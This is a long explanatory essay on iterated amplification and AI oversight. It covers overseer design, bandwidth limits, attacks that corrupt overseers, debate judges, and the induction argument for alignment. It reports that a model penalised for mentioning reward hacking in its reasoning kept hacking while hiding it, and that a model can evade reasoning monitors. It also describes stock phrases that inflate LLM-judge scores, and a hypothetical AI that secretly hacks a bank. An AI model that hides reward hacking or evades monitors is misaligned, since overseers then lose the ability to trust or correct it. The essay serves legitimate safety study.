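A program can be the overseer even when it would be far too slow to use by itself. Christiano suggested that someone might write an algorithm that works but takes exponentially long, and that amplification could make it competitive. A reader asked whether iterated amplification would then be just one way to approximate a slow algorithm, and whether a more specialised method might do so as well or better. That is a fair description of the permutation task. Christiano wants a person as overseer because people can express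 far more than a hand-coded program, even if they are allowed to read only small inputs.

CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, defines amplification as enhancing the abilities of an overseer, which can be a human or an AI. The overseer here is the input to amplification, whereas Cotra uses the term for the output.

### The dispute over Cotra's pseudocode

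Cotra writes that, after the first model has learned from H, the amplified system "takes over the role of H as the overseer". But H never changes in her pseudocode. A reader thought this was a mistake and proposed a version that replaces H in every round:

```
def IDA(H):
    repeat:
        A <- Distill(H)
        H <- Amplify(H, A)
```

Another reader answered that H is a human, so it makes no sense to assign a new value to H. In every round, an ordinary person oversees the training with help from the current AI.

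To compare the two versions, call the starting person H₀ in the reader's code. The first pass trains A[1] from H₀ and then sets H₁ = Amplify(H₀, A[1]). The second trains A[2] from H₁ and sets H₂ = Amplify(H₁, A[2]). Substituting these into the reader's code gives the following rounds:

| Round | Cotra's code, with H fixed | The reader's code, with H replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A[1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[0])) ≈ Distill(H) | A[1] = Distill(H) |
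| 1 | A[2] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[1])) | A[2] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[1])) |
| 2 | A[3] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[2])) | A[3] = Distill(Amplify(Amplify(H, A[1]), A[2])) |

The two versions of the overseer match in the first two rounds, apart from the useless random model in round 0. In round 2, Cotra's overseer is H with copies of A[2], while the reader's is the whole previous amplified system, including its copies of A[1], with copies of A[2] added.

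The difference grows if the loop continues. Suppose distillation is perfect and the overseer, whether H or its replacement, consults two copies of the latest model. With H fixed, the first three models do the work of one, three and seven people, as in the earlier calculation. With H replaced, they do the work of one, three and nine, because each round triples the total. The tenth model does the work of 1,023 people if H is fixed and 19,683 if H is replaced.

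To get this extra growth, the reader's version must keep every old model in use. In round 2 its overseer consists of H, two copies of A[1] and two of A[2], and each later round adds two more copies. A fault in A[1] could therefore directly affect the training of every later model. In Cotra's version, developers can delete A[1] once A[2] is trained, although A[2] may have learned the fault.

Cotra's sentence and her code are compatible if "overseer" means whatever goes into Distill. In round 0 that is effectively H, and in round 1 it is Amplify(H, A[1]), so the amplified system takes over the role. H is still the same person. The reader who defended the code called that person the overseer, and so could say the overseer never changes. The 2018 experiments also keep H fixed. They use H′ in place of H to generate answers, but H′ is supposed to be a copy of H, not a stronger successor.

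### Passive and active overseers

Another reader of Cotra's post noticed that the overseer's job depends on the distillation method. The overseer serves passively as a template when the model learns by imitation or by inferring an expert's near-term aims, but actively rates what the model does when the model learns from rewards. The reader suspected that "overseer" was a poor name for the passive role, which doesn't really involve any oversight.

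A passive overseer does the work itself, rather than watching and correcting someone else's work as an overseer ordinarily would. In the 2018 experiments, Amplify(H′, A) answered each question without seeing how A would have answered it in a single call, and training then reduced the mismatch between the two answers. The amplified system did see A's answers to subquestions, and in the shortest-path task it could reject impossible ones, but these checks served to produce a good answer for A to copy, not to judge A.

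An active overseer can penalise a harmful answer that nobody foresaw, but it has to read the answer first, and the answer may mislead it. A passive overseer never reads the new model's answers, so they can't mislead it, but it also can't notice when the model goes wrong. The claim that a smarter overseer will catch a deceptive model therefore makes sense only for active overseers. With a passive one, safety depends on whether the overseer's own behaviour is good and how faithfully the model copies it.

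Christiano's plan combines imitation with ratings and uses the same amplified system for both. Hugh is in principle an active overseer who rates Arthur's actions, but most of these ratings never take place.

### What remains for the human to do

On Issawiki, Issa Rice describes a puzzle about where the human, H, fits in the loop. Many explanations put H at the root of the tree, where H breaks up the main question and combines the subanswers. If H stays there, the system will eventually lose out to AIs that don't wait for people, but if H leaves, it is unclear in what sense a human oversees the system.

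H would slow down training but not the finished model, which answers without H. If a model needs ten million ratings and H spends one minute on each, H would need 83 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A predictor such as H′ can supply most of the ratings, but it has to learn from people how to handle the hardest tasks. Rice doubts that people will have time to demonstrate the necessary decompositions when the world is changing quickly.

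Rice's solution is to phase Hugh out gradually. At first he rates actions alone, then with copies of the model as assistants. Eventually the models are better than he is at choosing subquestions, answering them, and working out how he would rate an action if he had a long time to think. One of them then replaces him at the root. The team may still ask him small questions, such as whether he really likes chocolate, when it is already 99.9 per cent sure of the answer. By this stage Hugh has no idea what the overall strategy is. Rice considers this essential to the scheme and thinks explanations that omit it make the scheme look uncompetitive.

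Hugh's judgement is still the standard, because the models are meant to predict what he would say with unlimited time and a team of advisers. He also remains the authority on his own preferences. But he no longer checks whether the models are predicting him correctly, and he couldn't do so on the large questions.

People might also keep the power to intervene. A reader of another explanation of the agenda asked how "we" could correct an AI whose overseer was itself an AI. The reply was that people could still tell the system to stop and let them change its algorithm. This relies on corrigibility, since the system has to comply. Someone who can intervene this way controls the process without supplying its training signal.

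Christiano goes further than Rice. When someone described amplification as a framework with a human in the loop, he replied that "The human isn't really an essential part". He thought it reasonably likely that the process would start from a simple "core" for corrigible reasoning instead of a person, although he expected the resulting systems to interact extensively with people. He was not optimistic that anyone would find a core that was highly competent from the start. A reader suggested that the core might not need to start out highly competent if it could think without a time limit and learn from the world what people want and how they behave.

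Starting from a core would remove the problem of H's limited time, but it would weaken Hubinger's argument for HCH, which depends on the tree consisting of people. A tree of cores would be only as trustworthy as the core, and nobody has built such a core.

### What an overseer may fail to learn

Even an amplified overseer that is better than the model at every task can lack information the model has. Informed oversight requires the overseer to be able to get the information the model has about its own output.

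Suppose a model makes an encryption key by multiplying two very large prime numbers, and anyone who knows the primes can read messages encrypted with the key. The overseer is better at mathematics than the model and finds nothing wrong with the key. Recovering the primes from their product is too hard for either of them, but the model doesn't need to recover them, because it chose them. To learn whether the model can read the messages, the overseer needs to know how the model produced the key.

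A model can also learn things that it can't easily pass on. It may have learned a complicated regularity from its training data that leads it to good actions, without having anything like an argument for them. In one discussion, a commenter proposed that the model give the overseer hints for judging an action. Christiano objected that hints favouring an action aren't enough when the overseer needs to know what is wrong with it, a problem that leads towards having models debate each other. He also thought that hints may not expose a regularity spread across a large amount of data.

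On Arbital, Christiano suggests several ways for Hugh to keep up with Arthur. Hugh could have enough time and resources to study Arthur's thoughts, copies of Hugh could share the work, or Hugh could approve only of internal changes that Arthur can make understandable to him. Arthur could also need Hugh's approval for individual steps of reasoning, so that Arthur never decides to look for errors in the ratings. One reader couldn't see how this would do more than move the errors down a level.

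The overseer sometimes has to approve actions it doesn't understand. Suppose a model running a factory lowers a temperature and the measured yield reliably rises, but nobody can work out why. An overseer that insisted on an explanation would give up a useful action, and competitors who accepted it would do better. A reader of Christiano's work asked why the overseer couldn't just approve the action based on its record. Christiano agreed that overseers need this kind of reasoning, but warned that it brings back the dangers of training on results. The yield may have risen, or the lower temperature may have affected the sensor. If the model can distinguish these cases and the overseer can't, the overseer will reward the model in either case.

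### Penalising what a model writes

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer an obvious place to look for what the model knows. The reasoning is useful only if it stays honest when training depends on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides evidence from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results:

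| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer that counted suspicious words would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the features in the first row are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

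These figures matter for Christiano's plan to penalise any deception that the amplified system finds in the new model's reasoning, because the penalty works only if examinations can detect deception. In Google's run, penalising the reasoning made examinations less informative. This was one small run without an amplified overseer, and a stronger overseer might have recognised the hacks from the solutions. But if an overseer detects deception mainly by reading what the model writes, penalising that deception can train the model to leave the evidence out of its writing.

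thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy, which is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that it can keep monitoring the reasoning. He also reports that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though its performance on hard tasks suffers.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) had already given the same reason for caution. It recommends monitoring a model during training but warns that using the monitor as a training signal could teach the model to hide bad behaviour. A monitor that isn't used as a training signal oversees the model in the everyday sense, because it watches the model and alerts people, but it isn't an overseer in Christiano's sense, because the model doesn't learn from it. A model does learn from a passive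 overseer, even though that overseer isn't watching it.

### "Amplified oversight" and "scalable oversight"

Shah and colleagues use "amplified oversight" for methods that aim to provide a training signal as good as one from a human who understood all of the model's reasons for its output. This is close to the aim of informed oversight. The definition specifies how good the signal should be, but not who or what supplies it. For sufficiently powerful systems, they want to use the abilities of AI systems for oversight as well, rather than rely purely on humans, because supervision gets harder as the model's abilities surpass the overseer's, especially at the scale and speed of machines.

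Other writers keep the human rater central. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes amplified oversight as using AI to assist human evaluation, for example through AI critics, debates between models, or Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. It treats getting better reasoning from a human rater as a problem of human-computer interaction. The results it reviews are mixed. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which finds faults in other models' answers, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone. Debate helped only when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

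*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses both "amplified oversight" and "scalable oversight" to mean the use of AI to extend the reach of human judgement. It lists iterated amplification as one method, alongside debate, critics and others. Amplification here applies to the overseer's judgement, as it does in CeSIA's definition, and does not require distilling the result into a new model or repeating the process. A person who consults an AI critic once is therefore using amplified oversight but not iterated amplification.

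Shi and colleagues also tested whether assistance makes people better overseers. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's. Without help, the groups were right on 62.5 per cent of questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent. Because the groups and the model made different mistakes, someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0 per cent.

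In one form of assistance, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All questions, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
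| Questions the model got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Questions the model got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

(The figures are the share of questions that the groups answered correctly.)

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the groups became much worse at correcting the model. The unassisted groups were right on about 500 of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while the groups with Sonnet's help were right on about 280. On questions that the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. For an overseer, these gains don't make up for the lost corrections, because agreeing with a correct answer doesn't improve the model. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 with Sonnet's help and 84.9 with Gemini's.

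When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people seldom chose the right one. On a set of questions about deception, they chose it in only 11 per cent of such cases where they picked a listed candidate. Gemini often left people with little to do; on questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons between conditions and don't establish that the assistance caused the changes. The results are still a reason not to assume that H with assistants is always a better overseer than H alone, particularly when the assistant has the same blind spots as the model H is judging. This would often be true in iterated amplification, where A[n+1]'s overseer gets its help from copies of A[n]. But Gemini chose the subtasks in this experiment, whereas in Christiano's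 scheme H chooses them. An H who decides what to ask may notice more than one who checks a form the model has already filled in, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

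## How much the overseer may read: high and low bandwidth

An overseer with assistants still has to read at least the question and the assistants' replies. Christiano's posts imply two very different limits on how much the overseer reads, and Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, named both. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to work on a task. The person reads as much of the material as time allows, delegates parts of the work in ordinary language and looks at the results. The main requirement is that the person is trying to help.

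A low-bandwidth overseer may read only items from a fixed, finite set. The limit applies to the original question and to every reply. Anything outside the set has to pass from copy to copy unread.

H could do the permutation task from the 2018 experiments with the items sealed in envelopes. To find σ^45(1), H has to read the 45 but not the 1. H can give A the envelope with the starting item and ask for the item 22 steps on, then do the same with the sealed reply. That leaves one step, which H can have looked up. H only has to distinguish 62 inputs, the powers from 2 to 63. By contrast, a person who reads for 15 minutes at 250 words a minute takes in 3,750 words.

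### What the limits amount to

Saunders took two sizes for the set of inputs from Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*: 10⁸, which would probably be safe, and 10³⁰, which probably wouldn't. Picking one item from n equally likely ones conveys log₂ n bits, so the limits are about 27 and 100 bits.

| What fits within the limit | 10⁸ inputs | 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 27 | 100 |
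| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Random lowercase letters | 5 | 21 |
| Words in any order from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Ordinary English, at one bit per letter | about 5 words | about 20 words |

For ordinary English, Saunders gives a range of 10 to 38 words. This allows only about 2.6 bits per word, about half the rate implied by the common estimate of one bit per letter. The last row of the table therefore gives a more cautious figure.

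Christiano's own figures measure something slightly different, the number of questions he would draw at random, by whatever harmless methods he might use to think of them, before finding one that corrupts the overseer. He feels "pretty safe" about 10⁸ draws and "pretty unsafe" about 10³⁰, and isn't sure where in between it becomes unsafe. He assumes the overseer is a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who knows about all the dangers anyone has thought of.

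The lower figure is close to what people could test. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. Christiano suspects that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. In a year, ten people would then find as many attacks as 20 million to two billion random questions would. Even at the highest rate, covering 10³⁰ questions would take them 5 × 10²⁰ years.

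Random draws also define a finite set. At most 10⁸ different questions can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more, because the probabilities can't add up to more than one. These are the most common questions, not necessarily the shortest, so the set might include a familiar sentence but exclude a random string of eight letters.

### A lookup table in place of the person

If H can receive only finitely many inputs, someone could record H's response to each one in advance and use the resulting table in place of H. In the permutation task, the table would have 62 rows. With 10⁸ inputs and 30 seconds for each, filling it in would take about 500 person-years, which is expensive but possible. If H's answer to an input varies, the table can include several answers, with one selected at random each time.

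The limit has to cover everything a copy sees before it finishes. If H reads ten messages in a row, each from a set of 10⁸, and remembers them all, there are 10⁸⁰ possible histories, too many to test or tabulate.

Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that an amplified lookup table could do some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it. H's intelligence is not a reason for less doubt, because it can affect the result only through the entries in the table.

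Dai asked why anyone would still use people as "human transistors" when a program could follow the same rules. Saunders answered with the example of a word in the middle of a sentence. A person can list the word's possible meanings, and other copies can then consider the sentence under each one. A program could do this with a dictionary, but if no dictionaries existed, it would be much easier to instruct a person than to compile a dictionary. Dai was not satisfied, since dictionaries do exist. Saunders's example still illustrates that people would contribute a very large number of small judgements that nobody has written down.

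### How one bad input spreads

Christiano calls a series of messages an attack if it makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. An attack might be a clever but misleading argument, a threat, or an odd pattern that happens to disrupt human judgement. A high-bandwidth overseer reads enough to be exposed to all of these.

Voting among copies of H can deal with random failures, but not with an attack by an argument that corrupts H. As an example of a random failure, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might be "struck by an irresistible urge to watch the world burn". This would happen about 1,100 times in the tree of 1.1 billion person-days that he thought might produce a relativity textbook. Voting fails against a corrupting argument because it will corrupt every copy that reads it, and they will all vote the same way.

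A corrupted copy can also pass the attack on by writing the argument into its reply. The copy that asked the question reads the reply and becomes corrupted too, and this repeats up the tree until it reaches the copy that answers the user. With more copies, there are more places for this to start. An outsider can start it by putting the attack in the input, and training on ratings can start it if the model finds an answer that exploits the rater. If the shortest attack needs 40 bits and each copy reads at most 27, no single reply can contain it.

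### Making the group harder to attack than its members

The limit protects H only if H can still answer long questions. Security amplification is Christiano's name for the problem of combining copies of H into a group that is harder to attack than H alone. He proposes that the group split every question until each piece is simple enough to be safe.

The argument needs a measure of complexity. Let µ(Q) be the probability that the random procedure described above produces the question Q. The complexity of Q in bits is

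k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q).

Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on H, and k₀ the complexity below which questions don't split further. If k₀ is less than k_A, the group can split a question of complexity k_A into pieces that are all too simple to be attacks, so the simplest attack on the group is more complex than the simplest attack on H. A group made of such groups is even harder to attack, and Christiano hopes that after enough rounds nobody could find an attack.

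However, a part of a question isn't automatically simpler than the whole by this measure. Half the time, Christiano's random procedure draws a question and then picks one of its N subquestions. If a subquestion Q′ can arise from several parent questions Qᵢ, then

µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Suppose that each parent has a complexity of 40 bits and 16 subquestions.

| Parents that lead to the same subquestion | The subquestion's complexity is below |
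|---|---|
| 1 | 45 bits |
| 32 | 40 bits |
| 1,024 | 35 bits |

The formula therefore guarantees progress only when a subquestion could have come from many different parents. "When did {a} happen?" meets this condition because it could come from questions about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu or thousands of other subjects. A subquestion that repeats most of its parent's wording doesn't meet it. If there are 16 subquestions, each has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected to find a better one.

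### Meta-execution on one short question

Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for splitting questions in this way. It builds on strong HCH, whose pointers serve as the sealed envelopes. Each copy of H sees a short message and chooses one small operation, such as opening an envelope, asking another copy a question or sending back a reply. It never has to decide what the whole system should do.

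Suppose a user asks, "Did the Great Depression cause the Spanish flu?" Letters in curly brackets stand for envelopes.

1. The top copy sees "What is the answer to the question with text {q}?" It leaves {q} closed and asks a second copy what kind of question {q} is.
2. The second copy distributes pieces of the text. One helper sees "the Great Depression", another sees "the Spanish flu", and a third sees the words that connect them. The second copy reports that {q} asks whether {a} caused {b}.
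3. The top copy asks when {a} began and when {b} began. Two other copies open these envelopes and put their answers, 1929 and 1918, into new envelopes {c} and {d}.
4. The top copy asks whether {c} is later than {d}, and another copy answers yes.
5. The top copy replies, "No, because {a} began after {b}." Other copies turn this into a sentence for the user.

The top copy has reasoned correctly about cause and effect without learning that the question was about an economic slump and a disease. It could have used the same steps for any two events.

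Suppose the user has inserted a manipulative passage into the question. The top copy learns only that {q} also contains a passage {e}, and can ask other copies what {e} claims. The manipulation can have an effect only if it still works after being split up and described by copies that each saw a few words of it. Christiano's example is an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". No copy needs to see those words together, so an attacker would have to get some copy to write the phrase itself. The copies can make this less likely by varying their wording at random. This defence wouldn't work for a phrase as common as "one more", because copies would keep writing it by accident.

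Distillation spreads the work over several rounds, so the procedure is less slow for a long document than it looks. Copies in an early round build up sentences from words, and the model trained on their work learns to process sentences safely. Copies in a later round can then hand whole sentences to that model.

Some attacks might work at every level, so that splitting the argument would never expose them. An argument could persuade H, a description of how it persuaded H could persuade H too, and so on. Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example of a bad argument like this, and wasn't certain that an argument with so much support should count as an attack. He published the proposal in 2016 and later added a note that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still thought the basic approach plausible.

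### Skills that don't come apart

Low-bandwidth oversight also prevents H from using some abilities. Dai's example is a person who has learned to translate from French by reading many sentences. This person can't explain the skill and can use it only by looking at a whole sentence, so copies who each see two or three words can't use it.

Christiano accepts this and proposes to split the task anyway. The translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may contain no knowledge of French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He describes the result as an "impoverished overseer" that can respond only to the billion most common questions. He hopes that such an overseer could still learn to use dictionaries, texts and human translators to recover the skill, and the trained model could store what it learned.

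Christiano also thought a direct decomposition would probably work. Copies would split a sentence in two at every possible point, list the plausible meanings of each part, and judge which combinations make sense. Dai tested this with an ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano could describe how the copies would reach one reading, but thought they might need to search a large database of usage to find the other reading.

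Dai pointed out that machines could already learn translation from pairs of sentences, whereas this approach requires them to learn theoretical linguistics, which they couldn't do. Amplification might therefore require a system to first learn a harder skill than the one it is meant to produce. Christiano acknowledged this as a general restriction on the method.

Errors are also hard to trace. If a customer sends back a bad translation, ordinary training adjusts every part of a neural network a little. There is no obvious way to make a similar correction to a tree of small questions when H stays fixed. Saunders suggested starting from the correct translation and working back down the tree, asking at each step how the subanswers should have differed. Dai doubted that copies of H without a feel for the language could do this.

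One commenter on *Prize for probable problems* concluded that iterated amplification can be safe if it splits tasks finely enough, or match the best systems if it doesn't, but can't do both. Christiano replied that he is trying to match particular training methods, such as reinforcement learning, and not every skill that an AI could copy from people. In his view, people are a useful but possibly harmful source of data, and deciding when to learn from them is a separate problem. This position is consistent, but it narrows the claim. A developer who trains directly on human translations may get a better translator, and Christiano's method has no safe equivalent of that training.

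### Learning to be helpful in small pieces

Dai's larger worry was that corrigibility might be like translation. People helping someone draw on a sense of what the person means, what the person would object to and when to check with them. They can't fully describe this sense, and they may need to see the whole request and its background to use it. An overseer that sees only fragments would take requests too literally and wouldn't notice when a sentence had two meanings.

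The impoverished overseer could try to learn helpfulness from people outside the system, as it would learn French. Dai argues that the same problem then arises with those people. If the system shows them a lot of material, it may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted judgement. If it shows them only small pieces, they can't use the knowledge it needs. He also asks what an amplified system of literal-minded copies would add to such learning that ordinary machine learning wouldn't.

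Saunders replied that a community of AI researchers could spend years working out how to recognise ambiguous requests and then train the people who act as H. H's instructions therefore don't have to come from one person thinking for 15 minutes. Dai thought that training detailed enough to work would amount to writing the program.

Christiano answered that corrigibility requires less than Dai had assumed. They discussed an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks a bank, not realising that its user would find this immoral. Dai thought the method ought to prevent this kind of failure. Christiano called it a mistake of competence, and said it would be incorrigible only if the AI hid the hack to avoid being corrected. The core of reasoning he hopes for only has to avoid working against the user and get better at understanding people as amplification continues.

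Dai then said that he had seriously misunderstood the term and had no strong intuition about the weaker requirement. He still wanted to know whether a system that met it could learn enough about people to attract users and compete with less careful AIs. Christiano considered the original post a reasonable but not decisive objection. The post won $5,000, half of the 2018 prize money, and Saunders's post on bandwidth won $2,000. Dai's argument is strongest as a point about usefulness, because a system that never tries to deceive anyone but often misreads requests might meet Christiano's definition, and few people would want to use it.

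Small pieces also make H's instructions harder to write. Suppose one copy asks what the user wants, and another asks which action is best according to the answer. Each question sounds sensible, but together they make the system pursue a rough model of the user's values as though it were exact. Christiano would have the second copy ask what to do given that the answer is only a best guess. A high-bandwidth overseer might notice the problem while working on the task, but a low-bandwidth overseer sees one question at a time, so someone has to foresee the problem and write a rule against it.

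### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Eric Langlois won the remaining $3,000 with an objection that applies even if no input can corrupt any single copy. He observed that meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can. One pointer could lead to a simulated computer's memory and another to its current position in that memory. An attacker might therefore write an input that makes the system as a whole run a program of the attacker's choice, even though every copy behaves well and follows its ordinary rules.

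A close parallel in computer security is return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who can't add code to a program strings together fragments it already contains. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue of software that can perform arbitrary computation by accident, describes this ability as extremely common in complex systems unless engineers take care to exclude it.

Langlois's objection involves the same property that makes strong HCH so powerful in Hubinger's results. In those results, H chooses which program to run in answering a question, while in Langlois's objection an attacker supplies the program through the input. Langlois noted that a framework can be Turing complete even if some systems built in it are not, but he suspected that any system useful enough to answer general questions would be.

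Saunders added that people might have to accept this and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find. But copies that see only fragments are less likely to recognise a harmful input, so the limit that protects each copy could make the whole system less secure.

When he announced the prizes, Christiano described Langlois's argument as a reason to expect security amplification to be harder than it looks. He had already raised the related danger that patterns of behaviour could spread through the group and come to pursue their own aims. He hoped to handle this by applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups, but said researchers lacked the tools to analyse it. No one has yet replied to Langlois's objection in detail.

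### Judging a picture from a few pixels

Christiano's example of a skill that may be possible to split, though it seems impossible, is recognising a cat. People do this at a glance and can't say how. He played a game in which two debaters who can see a picture try to convince a judge who can't. One says that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed. If the other disputes this, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the edge of the left ear. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at.

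After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. Amplification could follow the same chain in the opposite direction, from pixels to lines, from lines to ears and from ears to a cat. This addresses Dai's point about lost skills, but not Langlois's. One reader replied that the game works only when the judge can say what distinguishes the categories. People can tell apart two friends who look alike without being able to name any difference between their faces, and in such cases the debaters have no simpler claim to make.

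OpenAI tried a version in which the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, chosen by the debaters. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a more thorough test, in which the judge, a small neural network, saw only four of each picture's 36 cells. The table gives the share of pictures that the judge classified correctly.

| Pictures | Four random cells | Four ideal cells | Another network that sees the whole picture |
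|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Animals and vehicles | 39.3% | 70.2% | 70.9% |

With the ideal cells, the judge does almost as well as the network that sees everything. But the procedure that picked those cells already had that network's answer and searched for the four cells that would make the judge most confident in it. An adviser with other aims can instead choose cells that mislead the judge. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, which gives the adviser about 16 bits of influence over what the judge sees.

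In another test, the adviser chose both an answer and the cells to support it, and tried only to make the judge confident. When the judge had learned from random cells, the adviser's answers became less accurate as it searched harder. Accuracy fell on all six sets of pictures, by 3.1 to 22.8 per cent. Adding an opponent who could also reveal cells prevented this decline, but accuracy was hardly better than when averaging the judge's opinions over random cells. When the experimenters instead trained the judge on cells an adviser had chosen, it classified 95.8 per cent of the digits correctly.

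A judge that reads very little can therefore still be easy to mislead if someone else chooses what it reads. The judges here were small image classifiers that made wrong guesses, which is much less serious than turning against the user. The results still support Christiano's decision to measure an attack by how much selection is needed to find it rather than by its length.

Language models that grade other models' work can also be attacked. Text inside the work can act as an instruction to the judge, and researchers have found stock phrases that raise a judge's scores for many different answers while adding nothing to them. Some are only a few words long, so a strict limit on reading wouldn't necessarily keep them out. Christiano's estimate of 10⁸ safe questions was for a careful, well-briefed person, and it may not hold for a model in that person's place. A model is easier to test, since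 it can answer 100 million questions far sooner than ten people can write them. But if each round trains a new model, developers would have to repeat the test every time.

### How the verdict changes

With a high-bandwidth overseer, the system learns from people how to reason. The copies within it bring common sense to each task, and people can probably follow their solutions. Developers could build some version with existing techniques, and they wouldn't first have to settle how a rational agent should make decisions, because capable people often decide well without a theory. The main open question about capability is whether people can split difficult tasks into pieces that each take 15 minutes or a day. The main weakness is that one corrupted copy can corrupt the rest.

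With a low-bandwidth overseer, people first have to work out how to reason in small, explicit steps, which the AI then learns from. They need rules for splitting tasks that are both effective and corrigible, a clearer definition of corrigibility than anyone has given, and a way for copies that see only fragments to make progress on philosophical questions. The advantage is that people could test the overseer's inputs, and Christiano claims that the approach would keep working however capable the trained models became. He estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that amplification, if it works well, will use an explicit core of reasoning that people understand rather than a messy one learned from people.

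Saunders warns against crediting the method with the advantages of both versions at once. Christiano thinks the method could work, but his optimism is mainly about the low-bandwidth version, which doesn't rely on sensible people reading whole documents. A reader who finds the method plausible while imagining such people shouldn't become more confident because of Christiano's view. Saunders became more nervous about the method once he had separated the two versions.

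He still saw reasons to study high-bandwidth oversight. Other techniques might protect the trained model even if its overseer is vulnerable. Experiments with people who read freely can also inform work on the low-bandwidth version, since people who may read less will fail at any task these people can't do, and the tasks they can split may split further. Developers might also use high-bandwidth oversight temporarily, for limited tasks, while they look for something that scales.

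A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* thought that this last use could do harm. High-bandwidth oversight looks plausibly safe even if nobody solves the problem of attacks, and policymakers trying to win a war or survive economic competition may consider that problem too obscure to wait for a solution. They might then deploy an AI overseen this way when they would not have deployed an obviously dangerous one.

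## What each step must preserve for the result to be aligned

People will use the model produced by the last round. To trust it, they need a reason to think that whatever made the first system safe has survived every round. Christiano's argument has the form of a mathematical induction, in which a property holds at the start and each step preserves it.

### The four premises

Call the property C. Christiano usually calls it alignment, but he has said that benignness, corrigibility or something similar could take its place. His argument needs four premises:

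- Start: A[0] has C, or Amplify works whatever A[0] is like.
- Amplification: if A[n] has C, then Amplify(H, A[n]) has C.
- Distillation: if a system has C and is smart enough compared with the model it trains, that model has C.
- Strength: Amplify(H, A[n]) is smart enough compared with A[n+1].

If A[0] has property C, then Amplify(H, A[0]) has it too. That system is smart enough to train A[1], so A[1] also has C, and the same steps lead from A[1] to A[2] and so on. If A[0] is a random model, H does the first round alone, so H must have C instead.

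The strength premise is only about relative ability. In an online discussion, someone defending a similar argument for current language models pointed out that a new model is less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so the predecessor can instil good values early. The difficulty comes at the end of training, when the new model overtakes its predecessor. Christiano relies on a team of predecessors to stay ahead of the new model at that point.

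Christiano likes this structure because each step looks easier than the whole problem, though he expects one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty. People disagree about which. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) criticizes amplification but has no real objection to distillation, which he considers an empirical matter. A commenter on *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* was more worried about distillation. Iterated amplification seemed to this commenter a real advance in choosing a good training target, but they were very worried about getting a model that actually pursues it. Evolution, for example, selected for reproductive success and produced humans, who pursue many other things. The commenter thought this problem probably applied to every other approach based on machine learning as well.

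### Three meanings of "aligned"

Suppose an AI manages H's savings. It shares H's values if it weighs a comfortable retirement against gifts to charity as H would. It is corrigible if it keeps H informed, asks before doing anything drastic and lets H overrule it, even if it has only a rough idea of what H cares about. It is benign if it isn't working towards anything that conflicts with what H wants, though it might still lose all the money through incompetence.

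| Premise | C means sharing H's values | C means being corrigible | C means being benign |
|---|---|---|---|
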